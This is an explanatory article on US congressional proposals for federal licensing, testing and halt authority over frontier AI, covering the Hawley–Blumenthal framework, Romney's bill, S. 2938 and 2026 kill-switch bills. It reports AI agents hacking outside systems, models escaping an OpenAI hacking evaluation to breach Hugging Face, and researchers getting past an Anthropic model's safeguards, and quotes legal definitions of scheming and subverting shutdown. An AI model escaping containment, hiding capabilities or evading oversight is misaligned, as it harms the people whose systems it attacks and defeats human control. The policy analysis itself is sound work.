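# US congressional proposals for federal licensing and halt authority over frontier AI

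## What a federal AI license would be, and the first proposals for one

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed giving the federal government power to stop companies from developing, releasing or running a frontier AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; in 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its chatbot ChatGPT. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and no federal statute requires a developer to hold a license before training or releasing a model. In June 2026 the president signed an order setting up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators. The Hoover Institution notes that the order's text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

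### When and how government can intervene

Officials can intervene at three points. Before training, the model does not exist, so they can judge only the company's plans, security and record. Before release, they can test a finished model that the public cannot yet use. During operation, they can see what the model does in practice, but customers may already depend on it. Release here means deployment, or making a model available outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Once the weights are published, an order to the developer cannot bring the copies back.

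The legal means differ too. A license is government permission that a developer must hold before acting, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. For example, a company may not build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A condition on release is a duty, such as submitting to federal tests, that a developer must meet before it can lawfully deploy a model. Halt authority is an official's legal power to stop the training, release or operation of a particular model. If an overworked agency fails to act, a developer who needs a license must keep waiting, but under halt authority the developer may go ahead until an official orders a stop.

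The labels in a law don't reliably show which of these it contains. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish licensing, where an agency reviews and deliberates before it approves, from registration, where a company files information so that the government can monitor an activity. They add that the distinction is often unclear. Pesticide makers in the United States "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so the registration works as a license.

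### How a bill becomes law, or lapses

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, where most bills die. If it gets further, the House can pass it by simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can keep debate open, and closing it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a contested bill needs support from both parties in most years. The Senate can also pass a bill without a vote by unanimous consent, but any one senator can stop this by objecting. Both chambers must agree on the same text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber. Bills that have not completed this process lapse when the two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to start again. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. A framework, meaning a published outline of a future bill, has no legal text or legal force and does not go through this process.

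### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, published such an outline in September 2023. They were the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates it to 7 September, while the law blog Inside Privacy dates it to 8 September. This is probably because the senators described the plan to the New York Times on Thursday, 7 September, before announcing it, according to Kang (2023), in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*.

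Senator Blumenthal's office posted the framework as a one-page document. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licenses and work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. It would also track technical developments and effects on employment, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules.

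Licensing is one of the proposal's five parts. The others cover legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protections for consumers and children. The oversight body and private plaintiffs could hold companies liable for harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations, and Congress would clarify that AI falls outside Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and safety, and users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. People would also get notice and human review of consequential AI decisions, control over their personal data, and strict limits on generative AI involving kids.

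A drafter turning this page into a bill would have to settle its hardest questions from scratch. It contains no grounds for refusing a license. The wording could entitle a company that maintains every required program to a license regardless of its model's test results, or it could leave the body discretion to refuse. The page also omits revocation, and its audit power covers companies "seeking" licenses, with no mention of those that already hold one. These omissions matter in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the litigation risks of licensing, concludes that due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, and that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation.

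It is also unclear whether the framework would require a license to train a model. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a plan to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to license holders. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, also said companies would apply for a license when developing such models. Guha and colleagues, however, read it as a license to deploy. The reference to companies "developing" models favors the stricter reading, but the emphasis on testing before deployment suggests that the licensing decision would come after training. The rest of the page doesn't settle the question, since it gives no computing-power threshold or penalties.

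### The hearings of 2023

Both sponsors reasoned from the history of social media. When their subcommittee began its AI hearings on 16 May 2023, Blumenthal said that Congress had missed its chance to act on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. According to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he also called the loss of jobs the "biggest nightmare". Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb.

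The idea of a licensing agency came to that hearing from the industry, through OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for both the development and the release of models above a threshold of capabilities. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that, in reply to Senator John Kennedy, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the license. His version was firmer than the senators' later page because it included revocation and explicitly covered development. Altman also wanted the agency to block models able to copy themselves and escape into the wild, SecurityWeek reported.

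Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who also testified, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in a process similar to clinical trials for drugs. Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

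The subcommittee took up the framework on 12 September. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarizes the testimony. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the framework a strong and positive step. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, agreed that companies should not release models before they are safe, but called uncontrollable general AI science fiction and said that no country or company controls a chokepoint. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog objected that audits, assessments and certifications are "half-measures", because lawmakers who begin with guardrails never ask whether a given system should exist. His criticism addresses the framework's weakest point, since an agency that only checks whether a company keeps the right programs could not take up that question. It would need real power to refuse a license.

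Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. Two years later, the two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make federal testing a condition of release, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

### The Romney bill and the digital commissions

In the meantime, an actual bill included a power to refuse deployment. On 19 December 2024 Mitt Romney, Republican of Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with Senators Reed, Moran, King and Hassan. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Senator Hassan's office described it as the first bill to deal only with extreme national security risks from AI, by which the sponsors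 meant chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, if they are general-purpose or designed for outputs in those dangerous fields, and if people in the United States can use them. The review would run as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation, along with a baseline: how far a person could get toward such a weapon or attack without a frontier model.
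2. The developer runs the evaluation and sends in the results with written notice of its plan to deploy.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If it finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds, it may prohibit deployment, and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a fresh review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days.

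Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

The office could refuse deployment, but the bill does not create a license. The office need not open a review, and the ban applies only to models it has already prohibited, so a developer does not need its approval to deploy. The bill does not explicitly require a developer to wait out the 90 days; it leaves timelines to later regulations. Training needs no permission either, although developers would have to follow federal standards for security and adversarial testing while building the model. The bill would require an evaluation and notice before release and give the office halt authority at that point, but it has no procedure for reviewing a model already in use. It was introduced about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended and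 lapsed with it; AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

Two bills from 2023 would have set up commissions for large online platforms instead. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms inside a new Digital Consumer Protection Commission. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a platform company, including one that offers generative AI, would need a license to operate once its monthly users and net annual sales passed set levels, and its top executives would certify compliance every year. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platforms Commission Act would have had a federal commission consider technical standards for areas such as data portability and age verification. A company's size is a weak proxy for what a frontier model can do. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI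 was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a test based on user numbers would have missed it.

### The case for licensing and the objections

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy argued for licensing frontier models on the grounds that they could scale up targeted phishing and help non-experts cause pandemics, and that even leading companies struggle to predict when new skills will appear. Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the risk of pandemics. They found that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to those students had got from chatbots, and suggested that controls on laboratories might do more good. Their comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models. Their point about laboratories has aged better, but it supports regulating laboratories in addition to models, not instead of them.

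Supporters also argue that nobody outside a company can check the safety of its models in time. They compare AI models to surgeons, whom the state licenses because patients cannot judge them before an operation. OpenAI researchers applied this reasoning to training too, because thieves may steal a model, or its owner may use it internally and never release it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, accepts the need for standards and a dedicated agency but rejects the license. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he notes that the FCC sets rules for every device that emits a radio signal, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. Rules of that kind would bind small developers as well as large ones, which matters for fraud and deepfakes because a small model is enough to produce them. They are less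 suited to the case that worries supporters of licensing, in which one new model is dangerous and somebody has to decide about it before release.

That decision requires officials who can tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one, and the strongest objections concern whether they could. Engineers can design a crash test because they know what cars are for, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer also keeps updating it, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new license. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examined whether approval modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suits frontier AI and found several problems, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. Anna Lenhart, a former head of an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that it was hard to see how one body could have the expertise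 for everything from self-driving cars to housing.

Romney's bill partly addresses this. Its office would have judged only five kinds of risk, hired up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules and borrowed staff from other agencies. The FDA also offers some precedent. It had approved 950 medical devices with AI in them by August 2024, by the count of Guha and colleagues, and has begun to let makers clear certain future updates in advance. But each of those devices has a defined medical purpose, and the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, over three times as long as Romney's office would have had. The office also could not have required tests for anything beyond its five risks. A model able to copy itself and escape, the case Altman raised, would have counted only to the extent that it posed one of those risks.

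An agency must also be able to find the people who need its license, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think it could not do so for long. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they observe that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, then among the most capable open models, which was trained on 384 graphics chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they list. They argue that a license for models above a threshold could be enforced for a few years at most without draconian surveillance of computing.

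A few years may be worth having if governments use them to prepare. Setting the threshold is a harder problem. If it stays at a fixed number of operations, better algorithms will let developers build equally dangerous models below it. The Center for AI Policy would therefore adjust the threshold for efficiency, but an adjusted threshold covers smaller and smaller developers as costs fall, which strengthens the next objection.

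That objection is capture, in which the licensed companies come to steer the regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the industry's lobbying for licenses in 2023 as capture already under way. Wheeler saw the pattern at the FCC, where broadcasters gradually wore down the public duties attached to their licenses but kept the protection from competitors. Compliance costs also favor large companies, which can spread them over far more revenue than a start-up can. The proposals offer some defenses. The framework has conflict-of-interest rules, Romney's bill declares that new requirements should not bar new entrants, and the Center for AI Policy suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk. The most effective defense is probably the 10^26 threshold, because it exempts small developers as long as it stays above what they can afford. Conflict-of-interest rules can slow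 the movement of staff between the agency and industry, but they don't help if the agency depends on the companies for technical knowledge.

Critics sometimes claim both that licensing is unenforceable and that it would crush competition. Both can be true only if law-abiding small firms comply while malicious or foreign developers do not. That is possible, but critics would have to show it for frontier models, which still take very large data centers to train. Under Romney's bill, owners would report large data centers, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would verify their foreign customers.

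Developers who publish their weights could lose the most from licensing. Romney's bill counts publication as deployment, so the office could forbid it, and a developer who gives a model away has no sales to pay for compliance. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if thousands of applications come to run on a few licensed models, one security flaw will expose them all. They add that outside researchers find such flaws sooner when they can inspect a model. Supporters of licensing answer that a company can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Both claims are true, and which should carry more weight depends on the model. If a model gives real help toward a biological weapon, finding the flaw after publication is too late because the weights can't be withdrawn.

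## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: federal testing as a condition of release

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the Senate. Their 2023 framework had proposed an independent body to license developers. The Act would instead set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy a model unless they did. The program's official purpose is to collect test data for Congress to use in deciding on permanent regulation.

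### Which models and developers it covers

The Act applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The Secretary therefore could not lower the threshold alone when training becomes cheaper.

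A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Starting a training run is enough to qualify, so the duties can begin before there is a finished model to test. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model has the same duties.

The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. Access through a website counts even though the weights stay on the developer's servers. Read literally, the definition also covers a trial with a single outside customer.

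### What the tests would look for

The program would measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It also covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior, and attempts at any of these.

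The Act defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly. The definition covers a system that subverts oversight or shutdown, changes its safety constraints without authorization or pursues goals its designers did not intend. It also covers one that merely behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that answers in French after a user has asked for English. The Act defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The breadth does little harm while the definitions only guide data collection, but a later law that banned models on these grounds would need narrower definitions.

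Red teams (testers who play the attacker) would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. They would try to bypass a model's safeguards with jailbreaks at least as strong as those the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, independent outsiders would also run classified assessments. Each participant would then get a formal report on the risks and safety measures, and the department would develop recommendations for containing and reducing the risks.

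### The duty to take part, and the missing pass mark

Section 4 contains everything that binds a developer:

1. The developer must participate in the program.
2. On request, it must give the Secretary the materials necessary to carry out the program. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture.
3. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying with both duties.
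4. Anyone who breaks either duty, or the ban on deployment, pays a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of the violation.

None of these clauses refers to test results. A developer meets the condition by taking part and supplying information, however badly its model performs. The Secretary cannot fail a model, or grant or withdraw approval. The Act therefore sets a condition on release but creates no license or halt authority.

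Some press reports overstated the bill's requirements. Nextgov wrote that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the fine would run for every day a tool operated without government clearance. The bill includes no such criteria or clearance. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be held back until the developer had shown that its product complied, but the bill places the duty to comply on the developer and sets no standard for the product. Senator Hawley's office accurately described the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) as requiring developers to submit product information before deployment.

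The department could still hold up a model, because the Act doesn't define "participate" and officials might decide that a developer has participated only when the tests are finished. The Act sets no deadline for testing, whereas Romney's bill gave its office 90 days, so a slow program could delay a release for months without ever finding the model unsafe. A developer could argue in court that the program's task is to "offer" testing and that the Secretary has no power of approval, but a deadline in the text would settle the matter.

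The Act gives the department 90 days after enactment to set up the program but sets no later start date for the ban, so on its face the ban would apply before there was a program to join. The Act also has no transitional rule for models already on the market.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight. If the department took its full 90 days to start, it would have 270 days to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The bill thus leaves licensing to be studied, whereas the senators proposed it outright in 2023. The plan would also have to outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and consider whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The Secretary would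 update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The department would also study artificial superintelligence. The Act defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If such AI seems likely to arise, the department must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The Act only requires the department to propose these options, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

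*Review* (2025), from the industrial security trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, concedes that the department would get no regulatory oversight of developers. But it argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is a de facto regulatory scheme, and that it would certainly grow into an active one. The first claim is fair, since a developer who faces a daily fine is regulated in any ordinary sense. The prediction is weaker because, although the sponsors intend the program to lead to permanent rules, Congress would have to vote for those rules separately.

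### Four test cases

If testers found that a model helps amateurs break into the controls of a power grid, its developer could still lawfully release it the next day, provided the developer had taken part in the testing and supplied everything the Secretary requested. The department could recommend safeguards but not impose them. Congress would learn of the result in the next version of the oversight plan, possibly months later, because the Act contains no procedure for an urgent warning. Customers might never hear of it, because the testing is classified and the Act doesn't require the department to publish results.

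A developer can keep its weights unless the Secretary asks for them. If it refuses a request, it is in violation and may not deploy the model. The fine accrues even if the model is never released, because it applies to the duty to supply information as well as to the ban on deployment. The developer's best defense would be that the weights are not "necessary", since testers could query the model on the company's own servers.

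At the minimum fine of $1 million a day, a 30-day violation would cost $30 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The fine would be about 0.3% of that, or roughly seven hours of spending. A leading company might well pay it rather than delay a major release, while even the minimum could ruin a small developer. The Act sets no maximum, so a court could impose a much larger fine, but the Act gives no guidance on when to do so.

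Using a model only within the company is not deployment, so the ban doesn't apply. The duty to participate probably does, because it depends on building or owning the model, not on releasing it. The company could object that an internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but that would be hard to defend if the model wrote code for products the company sells nationwide. If the duty applies, the Secretary could request the weights and test the model, but could not stop the company from using it internally.

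By autumn 2026 this was a prominent concern. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. Two weeks later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told a Senate hearing that evaluations should be compulsory during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

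The Act doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Their developers need not take part, answer requests or wait before release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. When the senators introduced the bill, the threshold had appeared to exempt only models behind the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

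The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, may still exceed the threshold. Nesov also gave an example of how more efficient training weakens it. If newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that took 3 × 10^26, and the Act would not cover the new model. Nesov's figures are guesses, but any gain in efficiency has the same effect.

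Computing power still has a practical advantage as a threshold, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would track the risk better, but someone would have to test a model to learn whether the testing law applied to it. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. This measure would miss abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning.

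The sponsors anticipated part of the problem by requiring the oversight plan to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. But the plan could take a year, followed by another act of Congress. It would be better to apply the threshold to companies, so that a developer that had trained any model with more than 10^26 operations would have to enter all its most capable models into federal testing. If Nesov is right about Claude Fable, this would cover Anthropic's smaller models too.

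### The sponsors' reasons, and Hawley's liability plan

In 2025 the sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to find out what companies were building. Hawley said AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not come second to the technology. Blumenthal accused companies of rushing unsafe products to market without basic testing, and wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, jobs and liberties. The senators described the bill as an alternative to "hands-off" proposals, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the bill.

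A year later, in September 2026, the senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote after AI agents had hacked into outside systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter, in which they said the attacks had removed any lingering doubt that the agents could damage the country's cyber infrastructure. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote. This is a good argument for compulsory testing, but the Act seems to fall short of what the incidents call for, because it gives nobody the power to act on a bad result. ARI and its allies asked that same week for binding safety standards set by the government, which the bill doesn't contain.

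Hawley proposed adding liability. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he compared AI agents to other products and said that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to Roll Call, his plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the day after the hearing that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat of Connecticut, had introduced the bill.

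Hawley had already proposed the AI LEAD Act with Senator Richard Durbin in 2025. The bill would apply product liability law to AI so that consumers could sue over harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. It does not require particular steps in development and relies on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

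Liability and testing could reinforce each other. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and outsiders struggle to prove that a company did so. Under S. 2938, the developer would have a federal report identifying its model's risks. Releasing the model anyway would be strong evidence of recklessness, if a court could see the classified material. Criminal cases would be harder to prove; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove fault. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

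### Objections to the program

If developers hand over weights, somebody could steal them from the government. The Act sets no security standard for weights the government holds and no limit on how many officials may have access, and it allows outside assessors, which could mean more copies. Supporters can reply that the testing would be classified, that the Energy Department has long guarded nuclear weapons secrets, and that the Secretary need not take a copy if testers can work on the developer's premises. These are good reasons to think the department could keep the weights safe, but the Act doesn't require it to. An amendment could require testing on the developer's premises unless the Secretary showed why that was inadequate.

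The department is better suited to testing for some risks than others. Its national laboratories have classified facilities, powerful supercomputers and expertise in nuclear weapons, which would help it test for weaponization. The program must also assess risks to civil liberties and the labor market, where the department has no comparable background. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to take staff and computing time from other work. The oversight plan may recommend a new agency or a larger budget, but testing would have to start without either.

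Republican leaders object that regulation would slow American companies in the race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst also stressed competition with China. The argument is stronger against a license than against this bill, which lets no official refuse a release, although an open-ended testing period could still cause real delay. The ban covers any "person" who deploys an advanced system in American commerce, so a Chinese developer offering one to American customers would face the same duties, though the fine would be harder to collect.

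### Status

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the senators introduced it. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no action after that. The bill's two cosponsors are Blumenthal, who joined at the start, and Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, who joined in March 2026. Blackburn is the only one of the committee's 28 members to sign on, but she chairs a subcommittee, which might be enough to get the bill a hearing, according to Chemical Facility Security News. At the end of September 2026, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

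## Power to block a release or order a shutdown: the bills of 2026

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would help federal testers discover that a model was dangerous, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the model. Several proposals from 2026 would create that power. Their sponsors were responding to a summer when AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into outside systems. In July an agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a combination of GPT and an unreleased model broke out of an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By September, researchers who had left leading AI companies were warning publicly about the technology, and lawmakers in both parties wanted more oversight, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators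 consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

### Who could stop what

Representatives Ted Lieu, Democrat of California, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican of Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, and Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts, put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a much broader bill that includes an emergency power to suspend models. In the Senate, majority leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, has written two bills of his own. Senator Bernie Sanders, independent of Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat of Texas, want to ban superintelligence outright.

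| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What the government could stop | How a company could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A serious incident outside testing | A running model | Petition the Secretary within 48 hours; go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
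| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Not settled | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Release | Federal court |
| Warner's July bill | The Attorney General enforces a fixed duty | Failure to give the National Security Agency early access | Release without that access | Seven days to comply after a warning |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new cabinet-level agency | A general pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Development and release | The sponsors' summary mentions no appeal |

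Only the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill cover training. The others apply once a company is about to release a model or is already running it.

### The kill switch bill

The Lieu–Moran bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a model down entirely. It covers systems that were built with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, are offered to others, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the earnings requirement could exempt a new model until its second year, because it would have no earnings from the year before. The department could change this, since it must update the definitions by rule every year.

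The Secretary could issue an order only if there were a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, are when a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify.

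Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. The 30-day total is about 6% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty is a far stronger deterrent than the minimum fine in the 2025 bill. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face hack and a June dispute over the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. The bill probably would not have covered either. It excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation that had prompted them to hack. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but OpenAI could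 answer that the evaluation was still running. In the Anthropic case, Amazon researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. A model that helps a user who has tricked it is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own, and here too the evidence came from research. The sponsors could address cases like the Hugging Face hack by applying the exclusion only to tests that stay inside the developer's own systems.

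### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a higher trigger but a wider reach. The Secretary of Commerce would need to find a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the procedure:

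1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary may issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
3. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

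Ignoring an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

This power could stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company, which matters because the models involved in the Hugging Face hack included an unreleased one. But the bill's high threshold might have ruled out an order in that case. Although the hack was a cyberattack of the kind the bill describes, the Secretary would still have had to show a material risk of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the bill for making developers report many incidents in which nobody was harmed while letting the government act only on very large dangers.

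The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. The Secretary could not use this power against those models, even if one proved dangerous.

### The Senate draft and Warner's bills

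The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen's sources, who included two Senate aides, said the negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge such a decision in federal court. The draft would also override some state laws.

The negotiators have published no text, and the details of the court's role will matter. If the government can block a release by itself and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market during the case. If officials need a judge's approval first, a company might release the model before the judge rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with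 government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

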